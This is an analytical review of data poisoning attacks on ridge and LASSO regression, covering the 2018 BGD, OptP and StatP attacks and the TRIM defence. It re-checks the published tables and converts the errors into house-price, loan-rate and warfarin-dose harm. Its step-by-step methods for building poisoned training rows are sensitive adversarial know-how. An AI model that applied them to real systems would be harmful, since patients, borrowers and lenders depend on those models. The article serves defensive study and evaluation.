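An attacker has to give the search a starting point, and the 2018 team used copies of random training rows with only the responses changed. Inverse flipping (InvFlip) replaces a response $y$ with $1 - y$, and boundary flipping (BFlip) rounds $1 - y$ to 0 or 1. For a house that sold for the median price of $163,000, InvFlip gives $626,900 and BFlip gives $755,000, the highest price in the file. BFlip gives nearly every poisoned house this top price because about 98 percent of genuine prices are in the lower half of the range.

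InvFlip is weak when responses are near the middle of the range. For example, it leaves a response of 0.5 unchanged, so the poisoned row is a copy of a genuine one. The team tried many ways of choosing the starting features, but none did significantly better than picking rows at random.

The attacker also decides which values the search can change. In a classification attack, the search changes only the features because the label is a category. In regression, the response is a number, so the search can change it along with the features. In the six-point example, a search that starts at (0.75, 0.25) and changes only the feature stops at (1, 0.25), with a clean MSE of 0.026. If it can also change the response, it stops at (1, 0), with a clean MSE of 0.047. A search that starts with the BFlip response of 0 also reaches 0.047, even if it changes only the feature.

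Finally, the attacker chooses which clean rows to measure the damage on. $W_{tr}$ is the MSE on the clean training rows plus the learner's penalty on large weights, and $W_{val}$ is the MSE on the validation rows without the penalty. Using $W_{val}$ requires a second set of clean data, and the search then favors models with high error on rows they were not trained on.

### BGD, OptP and StatP

These choices give eight possible attacks. The baseline, BGD, uses InvFlip and $W_{tr}$ and optimizes only the features. It adapts a classification attack from *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015). That attack raised LASSO's error at detecting malicious PDF files from 2 to 20 percent when the attacker supplied up to 20 percent of the training data.

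OptP is the name for whichever combination did best in each case, so it is not a single method:

| Model | Dataset | Starting response | Search moves | Damage measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Warfarin | BFlip | Features and response | $W_{tr}$ |
| Ridge | Loan | BFlip | Features | $W_{val}$ |
| Ridge | House | BFlip | Features and response | $W_{tr}$ |
| LASSO | Warfarin | BFlip | Features and response | $W_{tr}$ |
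| LASSO | Loan | BFlip | Features and response | $W_{val}$ |
| LASSO | House | InvFlip | Features and response | $W_{val}$ |

StatP generates poisoning rows without a search. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws random rows from a normal distribution with those parameters, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. The attacker then queries the model for a prediction on each row and sets the response to 0 or 1, whichever does more damage.

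Jagielski and colleagues describe StatP's rows as similar in distribution to the training data, but this is true only before rounding. If a category contains 5 percent of houses, its 0/1 column has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so a normal draw exceeds 0.5 and rounds to 1 only about 2 percent of the time. StatP therefore tends to leave out rare categories, and many of its rows will have no neighbourhood, or two.

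The 2018 paper motivates StatP with a simplified gradient. For ordinary least squares, this gradient correctly implies that a poisoned response should move further from the clean line. The version for features is wrong because the last step of the derivation replaces the poisoned response with the clean model's prediction. For the six-point example with the poisoned point at (1, 0), the printed formula gives a gradient of 0, while the true value is 0.125. The searches use the full formula, so the error should not affect the reported scores. Anyone implementing an attack from the paper should also use the full formula.

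### LASSO on the house and loan data

The most detailed results are for LASSO. The percentages are poisoning rates, and a dash marks a combination that the paper's tables leave out:

| Start | Search moves | Damage | House 12% | House 16% | House 20% | Loan 12% | Loan 16% | Loan 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvFlip (BGD) | Features | $W_{tr}$ | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
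| BFlip | Features | $W_{tr}$ | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.172 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| InvFlip | Both | $W_{tr}$ | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| BFlip | Both | $W_{tr}$ | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.0316 | 0.032 |
| InvFlip | Both | $W_{val}$ | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | – | – |
| BFlip | Both | $W_{val}$ | – | – | – | 0.030 | 0.0338 | 0.0376 |

At 20 percent poisoning, the best attack on the house data scores 6.83 times as high as BGD (0.369 versus 0.054), while the best attack on the loan data scores only 1.39 times as high (0.0376 versus 0.027). The paper's text attributes the house result to BFlip, but both of its tables list InvFlip, so a team repeating the experiment should run both attacks.

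Jagielski and colleagues conclude that moving the response along with the features works best. Their tables give little support for this when $W_{tr}$ measures the damage. With BFlip, moving the response leaves all three house scores unchanged, probably because nearly every response is already at the boundary. With InvFlip, it lowers the house score at 20 percent from 0.054 to 0.052, even though responses at the boundary can produce 0.172, as the BFlip rows show. The search apparently did not move the InvFlip responses to the boundary, perhaps because it stopped early or settled at a local maximum.

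The large gain on the house data comes from switching to $W_{val}$. When the attack uses InvFlip and moves both the features and the response, the switch raises the MSE from 0.052 to 0.369, a factor of 7.09. The tables have no row for $W_{val}$ with only the features moved, so they cannot show whether moving the response contributed to that gain.

The switch also doubles the clean rows available to the attacker, because BGD uses only the training rows, while an attack with $W_{val}$ uses the validation rows as well. Some of the factor of 6.83 may therefore come from the extra data and not from a better algorithm.

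None of these tables includes the score of the starting rows before any search, which would be a useful baseline. Suppose an attacker copies random houses and gives each the top price, without any search, at a poisoning rate of 20 percent. With a very large training table, each prediction would rise by a fifth of its distance from the top of the scale. The prediction for an average house, at 0.20 on the scale, would rise by 0.16, which adds about 0.025 to the MSE. BGD's 0.054 is only about twice that, and the baseline would be higher with few training rows, because any poison does more damage then.

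### A ceiling on the training error

The score of 0.369 stays the same to three digits at 12, 16 and 20 percent, although the number of attacker's rows nearly doubles, and the paper does not explain why. The score is also higher than the MSE could be on the clean training rows.

The learner always has the option of ignoring every feature and predicting the average of all the responses it receives. Its fitted model minimises the training loss, so the total squared error cannot be larger than for that constant prediction. If the clean responses have mean $m$ (no more than 0.5) and variance $s^2$, and the poisoning rate is $\rho$, it follows that

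$$\text{MSE on clean training rows} \;\le\; s^2 + \rho\,(1-m)^2$$

For the prices in Kaggle's training file, $s^2$ is 0.012 and $m$ is 0.203. The ceiling is therefore 0.088 at 12 percent, 0.114 at 16 percent and 0.139 at 20 percent. It holds for ordinary least squares, ridge and LASSO, whatever rows the attacker chooses between 0 and 1. (A random third of the houses will have a slightly different mean and variance.)

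The published MSEs are presumably for test rows, which the ceiling does not cover. But test rows come from the same table as the clean training rows. For the test MSE to reach 0.369 at a rate of 12 percent, the poisoned model's MSE has to be at least four times as high on the test rows as on the clean training rows. This can happen when a model overfits badly, which maximizing $W_{val}$ encourages. A single run with a few very large errors could also dominate the average of five runs.

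A later run of the attack gives a much lower figure. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* applied the 2018 attack to the released files and reports errors of 0.085 for LASSO on the house data at 20 percent and 0.062 on the loans, though it may have measured the error on different rows. It would be worth rerunning the attack before quoting 0.369 as the damage that poisoning does to house-price models.

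### Ridge regression and the warfarin data

For ridge on the house data, OptP raises the MSE to 60.22 times that of the clean model. The largest ratio in the 2018 paper is 155.7, for a case it doesn't identify. If that case was LASSO on the house data, the clean MSE was about 0.0024, a fifth of the variance of the prices, which is plausible for this dataset. A ridge model with the same clean MSE would have risen to about 0.14.

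Ridge may generally be harder to poison than LASSO. Xiao and colleagues also found ridge slightly more robust in the PDF experiment, and they suggest this is because it spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so each training row has less influence. LASSO was much less stable, and a few poisoned rows made its feature selection little better than random.

Later ridge attacks on the same released files score much lower than 0.14. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, by Şuvak and colleagues, also treats the attack as a two-level problem. It replaces the learner's training with the condition that the derivative of the training objective is zero, then solves the resulting single problem to a local optimum. The poisoned rows are added in batches. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues changed the method so that all the poisoned rows are present from the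 start and the solver improves one batch at a time. At their 20 percent level, this reached 0.0274 on the house data and 0.0251 on the warfarin data.

They describe the two-level approach as stronger than gradient search in almost all cases, so a score this much lower is surprising. But their set-up holds the responses fixed, moves only numerical features in this comparison, and uses less poison, because its 20 percent is the ratio of poisoned to clean rows, or 16.7 percent of the combined training set. Their MSE is also probably measured on the clean training rows, since the attack maximises that error, and so the ceiling applies to it. The gap between 0.0274 and 0.14 is therefore not good evidence about which attack is stronger.

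Jagielski and colleagues plot their warfarin results but don't tabulate the MSEs, and they report the damage as changes in dose. They say StatP and OptP perform about equally well against ridge regression on both the warfarin and loan data.

StatP beats OptP by 11 percent in one case, LASSO on the loan data. If that comparison is at the 20 percent rate, StatP's MSE is about 0.042. An attack with no search and less information should not beat the best of several optimised attacks, so the searches evidently missed better solutions. On the malicious PDF files, StatP beat both OptP and BGD by 40 percent against ridge. The paper attributes this to StatP pushing every feature to 0 or 1, where the most damaging rows tend to be.

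### Choosing the best attack, and the missing spread

Picking the strongest combination for each model and dataset is reasonable for a defender who wants to know how bad an attack could be. It is less fair as a comparison between algorithms, because OptP's result is the best of several attempts and BGD's comes from only one. Even if every combination were equally good, taking the highest of several scores would give OptP some lead by chance. The paper also does not report whether the team selected the combinations on the test rows or on separate ones. If it used the test rows, the winning scores are biased upwards.

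The tables give averages over five runs with no standard deviation or range, so a reader cannot tell whether the smaller differences would hold over another five random splits. These include most differences in the loan results, which are a few thousandths, and StatP's 11 percent lead over OptP. The omission matters little for a gap as large as 0.054 against 0.172.

### Running times

On the house data, OptP took about 337 seconds against ridge and 408 seconds against LASSO. On the loans, it took about 160 seconds against LASSO. StatP produced the same number of rows thousands of times faster, in roughly 0.1 seconds on the house data and 0.01 seconds on the loans. The team ran the experiments on four 32-core machines and searched for several poisoned rows in parallel.

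The attack took only 2.5 times as long on the house data as on the loan data, a smaller difference than the column counts suggest. Each gradient step solves a linear system with one unknown per weight, and the work of solving it directly grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. The loans have 90 unknowns and the houses have 276, so this step should be about 29 times as slow for the houses. Refitting the model probably takes up much of the time, or the loan search may have needed more passes.

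The slowest reported run took seven minutes, which is hardly an obstacle for an attacker. At that speed, even trying all eight combinations with seven step sizes each would take only about six and a half hours. StatP's real advantage is that the attacker does not have to know the learning algorithm or the individual training rows.

### Attacks designed on other data

The team also tested black-box attackers, who design their poisoned rows on a substitute dataset. The figures below are the MSE from these transferred rows divided by the MSE from rows designed on the real training data, so a value above 1 means that the transferred attack did more damage:

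| Dataset | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | OptP | 1.092 | 1.301 |
| Warfarin | StatP | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loan | OptP | 1.028 | 1.100 |
| Loan | StatP | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| House | OptP | 1.779 | 0.479 |
| House | StatP | 1.034 | 0.886 |

Ten of the twelve ratios lie between 0.886 and 1.301, so hiding the training data gave little protection in these tests. (The paper's text says that transferred OptP attacks on LASSO had MSEs 3 percent lower than the originals. The closest figure in the table is 1.028, which is 3 percent higher.)

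Both exceptions are OptP attacks on the house data. The transferred attack did less than half the damage of the original against ridge, but 78 percent more against LASSO. An attacker who can see the training data could have used the same transferred rows, so a perfect search would never do less damage than a transferred attack on the same model. Either the original search missed a much better attack, or the results vary so much between splits of this table that an average of five is unreliable. The paper leaves the ridge exception for future work.

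A theoretical result suggests that attacks do not always transfer. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a problem in which LASSO has to select the relevant features. With high probability, one irrelevant feature is "unstable", meaning that a few poisoned rows would get it selected. An attacker can find this feature by examining the data, but otherwise has to guess.

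That proof does not contradict the transfer results, because it concerns which features LASSO selects in a specially built problem, not its MSE on real data. It is relevant mostly to the house table, where the random split determines which rare categories appear in the training rows, and a substitute sample could easily contain different ones.

### Why the house data was easier to poison

Jagielski and colleagues blame the scatter in the loan data for the weaker attacks on it, but a theorem in their own appendix casts doubt on this. Let $f_0$ be the ordinary least squares model fitted to the clean rows. For any other linear model $f$,

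$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 = \sum_i \big(f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)^2 + \sum_i \big(f_0(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

The last term is the scatter of the genuine rows around the clean line. It does not depend on $f$, so it does not affect which model the learner picks after poisoning. The same poisoned rows would produce the same model if every genuine response lay exactly on the clean line. The paper proves this for ordinary least squares and notes that it extends to ridge. The identity also covers LASSO, provided the penalty strength stays the same.

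The best LASSO attack adds more than 0.35 to the MSE on the house data, while the total MSE on the loan data after poisoning, including the clean error, is only 0.0376. The difference between the datasets is therefore not just an effect of dividing by a high clean MSE. Scatter does not directly stop the fitted line from moving, but it could contribute to the gap indirectly, because cross-validation may choose a stronger penalty for noisy data.

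Where the responses fall in their range partly explains the gap. The average house price is at 0.20, which is 0.80 below the top. If the average loan rate were at 0.5, the squared distance to the boundary would be 0.25 instead of 0.64, and the ceiling on the damage would fall by a factor of about 2.5, well short of the observed factor of ten.

The number of rows per column seems to explain the rest better. It is about three times as high for the loans as for the houses. A model with few rows per column can fit its training data fairly well and still fail on new rows, and an attacker can exploit this by using $W_{val}$. Switching from $W_{tr}$ to $W_{val}$ multiplied the LASSO score by 7.09 on the house data but by only 1.175 on the loans, as one would expect if overfitting were the cause. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues found that extra categorical columns barely changed their ridge scores, but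 this is weak evidence against the explanation because those scores were probably for training rows. The explanation remains a hypothesis because there are only two tables to compare, and they also differ in other ways.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that linear classifiers can resist poisoning if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker must choose the rows to add from a small set. A classifier's boundary can move some way between two well-separated classes without misclassifying anything. In regression, any movement of the line away from the best fit increases the error, so the result doesn't contradict the 2018 team's view that tidy data is easier to poison.

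Their condition on the attacker's permitted rows may apply better to regression. In the 2018 set-up, each encoded column can take any value from 0 to 1, so opposite corners of the permitted region are $\sqrt{275}$, or 16.6, apart for houses and $\sqrt{89}$, or 9.4, apart for loans. Most of those corners describe impossible records, such as a house in a dozen neighbourhoods at once. Restricting the attacker to feasible rows would rule out the impossible corners in both datasets. If the house scores then fell much further than the loan scores, the size of the permitted region would be part of the explanation.

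## What the error figures mean in dollars, interest rates and doses

An MSE of 0.369 is hard to picture because it is both squared and rescaled. Taking the square root undoes the squaring, and multiplying by the range of the response undoes the rescaling. If $l$ and $u$ are the smallest and largest responses in the table, then

$$\text{typical error} = (u-l)\,\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The result is the root mean squared error in the original unit, which is usually higher than the average size of the errors.

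Taking the square root also shrinks the ratios that papers use to compare attacks. The largest ratio in the 2018 study, 155.7, corresponds to errors about 12.5 times as large in the original unit. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* proposes an attack whose MSEs are higher than the 2018 attack's by a factor of 1.3 on house prices, 1.5 on loans and 1.2 on warfarin. In dollars, percentage points and milligrams, its errors are only 14, 22 and 10 percent larger.

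### House prices

The house prices span $720,100, which gives these typical errors for LASSO. The attacks are at a poisoning rate of 20 percent:

| Model | MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, if the ratio of 155.7 refers to this case | 0.0024 | $35,000 |
| The mean price for every house | 0.012 | $79,000 |
| BGD | 0.054 | $167,000 |
| 2018 attack, as rerun in *With Great Dispersion* | 0.085 | $210,000 |
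| BFlip, damage measured by $W_{tr}$ | 0.172 | $299,000 |
| OptP | 0.369 | $437,000 |

The second row shows the error from predicting the mean price for every house, which requires no model. The typical error is the standard deviation of the prices, $79,443. Every attack in the table produces a model that does worse than this, and OptP's MSE is 30 times that of the mean prediction. Valuing every house in Ames at $611,000 would be about as inaccurate as using the OptP model.

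The $437,000 figure may not describe any single model, because 0.369 is an average over five runs. Four nearly sound models and one with a typical error of about $980,000 would give the same average.

Always predicting the mean is also a useful baseline for errors on other scales. Doing so for house prices gives an error of 0.23 on the normalised scale that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use, so a house-price model can score well below 1 and still be no better than that baseline.

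A routine check on held-out sales would reveal damage as large as OptP's, even if some of those sales were poisoned too. If a fifth were poisoned and the model fit all of them perfectly, its errors on the genuine sales would still give it an MSE of 0.8 × 0.369, or 0.295. Predicting the average held-out price for every sale would give an MSE of at most 0.111.

BGD is harder to catch this way. The genuine sales contribute only 0.043 to the error, and predicting the average of the mixed prices gives an error of about 0.069, so a BGD model that fits the poison well could appear somewhat useful. The check is reliable only on sales the attacker could not have altered.

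### Interest rates

Jagielski and colleagues do not give the range of interest rates in their loan sample, but Lending Club's range in April 2014, 6.03 to 26.06 percent, is a reasonable substitute. On that scale, the best LASSO attack (MSE 0.0376) produces a typical error of 3.9 percentage points, and BGD (MSE 0.027) produces a typical error of 3.3 points.

If the 35 sub-grades were evenly spaced over this range, they would be about 0.6 points apart. An error of 3.9 points would then equal six or seven sub-grades, more than a whole letter grade. On a three-year loan of $10,000 that should have a 12 percent annual interest rate, a rate 3.9 points too high adds about $19 to each monthly payment, or about $680 in total.

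It is less clear whether the poisoned loan model is worse than predicting the average rate for everyone. *Examining Data in Python via Pandas*, a tutorial, summarises a smaller table of 9,578 loans, with rates from 6 to 22 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 points. Jovian, a site for learning data science, says that a table with the same columns contains Lending Club data from before the company went public. If the rates in the tutorial's table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predicting the average has an MSE of about 0.035, but the published figures are rounded, so it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05.

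The LASSO attacks on the 2018 loan data produced errors between 0.026 and 0.0376, in the same range. The poisoned loan model may therefore predict about as well as a constant. Since the clean model was also poor, comparing each model with the average might not reveal which was poisoned. This is only a rough guide because the smaller table covers different loans, but anyone with the released loan file can check it by computing the variance of the interest rates.

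### The warfarin case study

For warfarin, Jagielski and colleagues did the conversion themselves. They report how much OptP changed patients' doses at a poisoning rate of 20 percent:

| Share of patients at or above each value | Change, LASSO | Change, ridge | Initial dose (mg a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 37.20% | 31.54% | 15.5 |
| Three quarters | 93.49% | 87.50% | 21 |
| Half | 139.31% | 150.99% | 30 |
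| A quarter | 224.08% | 274.18% | 41.53 |
| A tenth | 358.89% | 459.63% | 52.5 |

The paper labels its rows by quantile, the value that a given fraction of patients fall below. For LASSO, the 0.25 quantile is 93.49 percent, so three quarters of patients have a change of at least that much. Half have a change of at least 139.31 percent, and a tenth have a change of at least 358.89 percent.

The paper's text describes the first two of these figures as averages, for example in stating that half of the patients have their doses changed "by an average of 139.31%". This understates the attack, because the quantiles imply an average change of at least 209 percent among the worse-affected half of patients. The text also calls 359 percent a maximum, but a tenth of patients have larger changes, and the corresponding figure for ridge is higher, at 459.63 percent.

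Each column is ranked separately, so a row does not describe one patient. The patients with the lowest doses may not be the ones with the smallest changes, and multiplying 15.5 mg by 1.372 does not give a patient's new dose.

The table also gives the changes as absolute values, so it does not separate overdoses from underdoses. But a dose that falls by more than 100 percent becomes negative, so for at least half of the patients, the poisoned LASSO model must have either more than doubled the dose or predicted a negative one. If a patient's dose should be 30 mg a week, an increase of 139.31 percent makes it 72 mg a week, or about 10 mg a day.

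The attack may not have caused all of the change. According to the text, the initial doses are the clean models' predictions, but values such as 21 and 52.5 mg a week look more like real prescriptions because they are exactly 3 and 7.5 mg a day. If they are real doses, the percentages include the error that the model made before the attack. That error is substantial, since the 2009 formula's average error of 8.5 mg a week is 28 percent of a 30 mg weekly dose. A column for the clean model's predictions would have shown how much the attack added.

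If the initial doses in the table are real, the poisoned LASSO model can also be compared with a fixed dose of 35 mg a week. The fixed dose is wrong by 139 percent or more only for patients who need less than 14.6 mg, fewer than a tenth of the total. The poisoned model is wrong by that much for half of all patients, so, as with the houses, it is far worse than having no model.

The paper reports a 75.06 percent change in dose for half of the patients at a poisoning rate of 8 percent. It does not name the model, and the figure is presumably also a median. An increase of that size would raise a weekly dose of 30 mg to 52.5 mg, and a tenth of the patients in the table already take at least that much.

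### From a predicted dose to a patient

A model this bad would probably never reach a clinic. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, a review of dosing methods, explains that developers validate a dosing formula by comparing its predictions with observed doses in a smaller, similar group of patients. Errors of 139 percent would be obvious at that stage unless the attacker had also poisoned the validation data.

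If such a model reached a clinic, the dosing software could reject extreme predictions. A limit of 10 mg a day would block the 72 mg weekly dose in the example above but allow one of 52.5 mg.

The next safeguard is the clinician, who uses the prediction as a guide and can compare it with other information. The same review describes a table in warfarin's package insert that recommends doses by genotype. A clinician who knows the patient's genotype can check the prediction against this table, which an attacker cannot change by poisoning a hospital's training data.

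*Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* presents its formula as a way to choose the initial dose, which doctors then adjust. *Integration of genetic, clinical, and INR data to refine warfarin dosing* (2010) derives formulas for this adjustment from the INR, a blood test of clotting, on day 4 or 5, together with clinical factors and, in one version, genotype. By then, the patient in the example would have taken 10.3 mg a day for four days instead of 4.3 mg, a total of 41 mg instead of 17 mg. An attacker could also poison the patient records used to learn an adjustment formula.

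These safeguards do not prevent all harm even without an attacker. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that complications from inappropriate warfarin doses are among the most common reasons for emergency room visits. The percentages in the 2018 table measure prediction errors, so they do not estimate how many patients an attack would injure.

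### Errors small enough to pass

A smaller error may be more dangerous because nobody has an obvious reason to reject the dose. The best evidence comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, which added 2 percent poison to the warfarin data and trained seven kinds of model. The median of the models' average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week, or by less than 0.4 mg a day.

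With this small increase, about 21 percent fewer patients had an acceptable dose, which the study defines as one within 20 percent of the true dose. If 40 of every 100 patients had an acceptable dose before the attack, about 32 would have one afterwards.

An average error of 11.07 mg is still lower than the 13.0 mg that the 2009 paper found for a fixed dose. The poisoned models might therefore pass this comparison, which the 2018 model would fail, although the two figures come from different groups of patients. A doctor also wouldn't learn much from one patient whose prediction was 11 mg too high or too low, since clean models often make errors of that size.

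The poisoned rows in this experiment are easier to notice than the errors they cause. The Flip attack copies the records of patients whose doses are near one end of the permitted range and gives the copies the dose at the other end. According to the study, extremely high or low doses would raise suspicion, so the attack is limited to a permitted range. Someone inspecting the training data might still wonder why a group of patients with very low expected doses were all on the highest dose in the table.

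A small error in interest rates could also be valuable to an attacker. If poisoning lowered every predicted rate by half a percentage point, the lender would lose $50,000 a year in interest on $10 million of outstanding loans. If the model's errors previously averaged zero, the MSE would rise by only the square of the shift, which is 0.0006 on the 2014 scale. The lowest LASSO score in the 2018 loan attacks was 0.026, so a change of 0.0006 would be easy to miss.

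Most attack research looks for the largest error an attacker can cause. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues choose poisoned rows that maximise MSE, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* describes a 2026 regression attack with the same aim. This is a reasonable way to find the worst case, but an attacker who wanted the model to stay in use would accept a lower MSE.

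### Measures that fit each use

For warfarin, the share of patients whose predicted dose is within 20 percent of the true dose is a good first measure, and the 2009 consortium also used it. It can show damage that an average error does not show. In the experiment with 2 percent poison, the average error rose by 2.3 mg for a neural network and by 1.7 mg for support vector regression, another nonlinear method, but acceptable doses fell more for support vector regression (14 percent) than for the neural network (11 percent).

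However, this measure treats a 25 percent overdose like a 300 percent one, and it does not separate bleeding risks from clotting risks. *Use of pharmacogenetics and clinical factors to predict the maintenance dose* estimates that the starting dose would be more than 2 mg a day too high for 6.5 percent of patients with its genetic model and 16 percent with a fixed 5 mg dose. A poisoning study could report this percentage and the equivalent for underdoses.

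*A Genome-Wide Association Study Confirms VKORC1, CYP2C9, and CYP4F2* defines over-anticoagulation as an INR above 4 in the first five weeks. The share of patients who cross that threshold is a more direct measure of harm than dose error. For a poisoned model, this share cannot be calculated from the warfarin table alone and would require a simulation of treatment, like the one Fredrikson and colleagues built for their privacy study.

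For loans, the average signed error in percentage points shows whether the predicted rates are too high or too low on average, which MSE does not show. The share of loans that the attack moves to a different sub-grade would show how many borrowers it affects. The *lending club* table in tidymodels has the interest rate and sub-grade for loans from early 2016, so a researcher could use it to match rates to sub-grades for that period, but loans from other years would need rates from those years.

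For houses, the share of sales predicted within 10 percent of the price is easy to interpret, and a few expensive houses can't dominate it. The average signed percentage error for each neighbourhood would reveal an attack that lowers valuations in one part of town but barely changes the city-wide error.

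## Testing defences on the three datasets

A defence must produce a usable model from a training set that may contain poisoned rows. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks, trains only on the rows the model predicts best. Later studies tested it on the same datasets and reached different conclusions, mostly because they made different assumptions about what the defender knows and how far poisoned rows lie from genuine ones.

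### How TRIM works

Suppose the training set has $N$ rows, of which $n$ are genuine and $p$ are poisoned. TRIM looks for the model $\theta$ and the set $I$ of $n$ rows that together give the smallest training loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\; L(D^{I},\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between choosing rows and fitting the model:

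1. Pick $n$ rows at random and fit the model to them.
2. Predict all $N$ rows with that model, including the rows outside the set.
3. Keep the $n$ rows with the smallest errors and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops changing.

In the six-point example, with its poisoned point at (1, 0), TRIM has to keep five points. Suppose the random start leaves out the genuine point at $x$ = 0.5. Ordinary least squares then fits the line $y = 0.091 + 0.515x$, with these errors:

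| Point | Prediction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.220 | 0.030 |
| (0.5, 0.5), outside the set | 0.348 | 0.152 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.477 | 0.273 |
| (1, 1) | 0.606 | 0.394 |
| (1, 0), poisoned | 0.606 | 0.606 |

The poisoned point has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and adds back the point at $x$ = 0.5. The next fit is exactly $y = x$, so the loss is 0 and the search stops.

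TRIM fails from one of the six possible starts, the one that leaves out the genuine point (1, 1). The line fitted to the other five points is $y = 0.2 + 0.2x$, which misses (1, 1) by 0.6 and the poisoned point by 0.4, so TRIM leaves out the genuine point again and stops. The MSE on the five genuine points is then 0.12, compared with 0.047 for no defence. The other five starts all lead to $y = x$. The published algorithm uses a single random start, but a defender could avoid the bad line by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest training loss. The bad line has a loss of 0.08, while $y = x$ has a loss of 0.

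TRIM always stops, because neither step can raise the loss and the number of possible sets is finite. In the 2018 experiments it took at most a few dozen iterations.

### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage that poisoning can do to a model trained this way. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best possible solution to TRIM's problem, $\theta^\star$ the clean model and $\alpha$ the poison ratio, $p/n$, which must be below 1. Then there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine rows for which

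$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,L(D_{tr},\theta^\star)$$

At a poison ratio of 20 percent, the factor is 1.25. (A poisoning rate of 20 percent is a ratio of 0.25, which makes the factor 1.33.)

The proof starts with the $n$ genuine rows, which TRIM could choose, so the best set has a loss no higher than the clean model's. At most $\alpha n$ of the chosen rows are poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are genuine. The squared errors of those genuine rows can't add up to more than the total for the whole set. Averaging that total over $(1-\alpha)n$ rows instead of $n$ gives the factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$.

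The bound holds for any distribution of the data and any way the attacker chose the rows. Earlier methods with guarantees relied on assumptions, for example that the features follow a particular kind of distribution, which is seldom true of real tables.

However, the bound applies only to the global optimum, which TRIM may not find. In the six-point example, the clean loss is 0, so the bound requires a perfect fit to at least four genuine points, but the line from the bad start passes through only one.

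The bound also does not cover the remaining $\alpha n$ genuine rows. Suppose four ordinary houses have $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, and a fifth, the only one in some rare category, has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The attacker adds a row at (1, 0). The line $y = x$ fits all five genuine houses perfectly, but the line $y = 0$ fits the four ordinary houses and the poisoned row perfectly too, so TRIM could return either line. If it returns $y = 0$, the bound holds for the four ordinary houses, but the fifth has an error of 1 and the MSE over all five is 0.2.

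The 2018 paper argues that the error on $D'$ will be close to the error on all the clean data if $\alpha$ is small enough. This is reasonable for a table with many similar rows, but less so for the Ames table, where a few houses can determine the weight of a category.

### The 2018 comparison

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with four older methods, including Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI. Huber regression squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of rows far from the model. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of rows, counts how many rows lie far from it, and tries another sample if there are too many. RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which comes from spam filtering, trains a model with and without each row and rejects rows that make predictions worse on a small validation set.

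The fourth defence was a robust regression method by Chen and colleagues. It assumes the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is not true of these datasets. It raised the MSE to up to 63,087 times that of an undefended model, so the team left it out of the graphs.

The attack was OptP, the best optimised attack for each model and dataset. These are the results for ridge regression on the house data, all converted to multiples of the clean model's MSE:

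| Defence | MSE | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 7.8 |
| Huber regression | 198 | 14.1 |
| RONI | 71.1 | 8.4 |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 2.2 |
| TRIM | At most 1.01 | About 1 |

Across ridge and LASSO on all three datasets, TRIM's MSE was never more than 1 percent above the clean model's. It was up to 1,295 times lower than Huber regression's, 75 times lower than RANSAC's and 71 times lower than RONI's. The highest MSE ratio the paper reports between an undefended model and the clean model is 155.7, so in its worst case Huber regression was at least eight times worse than using no defence.

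The paper's explanation is that its poisoned rows resemble genuine ones, whereas methods from robust statistics look for outliers. But TRIM also identifies poisoned rows only by their large errors, so those rows must have been outliers in at least that sense. The settings and the shape of the tables probably explain more than this resemblance does.

RANSAC needs a sample with little or no poison. If a fifth of the rows are poisoned, a sample of 25 has about a 0.4 percent chance of containing none, and larger samples have almost no chance. The team tried five sample sizes, from 25 rows up to the number of clean rows. With about 467 clean rows, three of the five sizes have fewer rows than the house model's 276 weights, so ordinary least squares could not determine the weights from them.

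Huber regression limits the influence of large errors but not of rows with unusual features, which OptP can create by pushing features towards the corners of the permitted range. The team tuned only the threshold between small and large errors. They used the scikit-learn version, which has a very weak ridge penalty by default, and a weak penalty makes overfitting more likely with 275 columns.

RONI suits attacks in which a single row, such as a spam email containing a whole dictionary, does visible damage. When 117 of 584 rows are poisoned, removing one changes the model little. RONI's validation set also had only 50 rows, and some of those could be poisoned too.

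The team also gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned rows, which a real defender would not know. RANSAC used that number too, but Huber regression does not need it. A fairer test would also have run TRIM with a wrong number.

TRIM was the fastest method, at 0.02 seconds on the house data. RANSAC took 0.33 seconds, Huber regression 7.86 and RONI 15.69.

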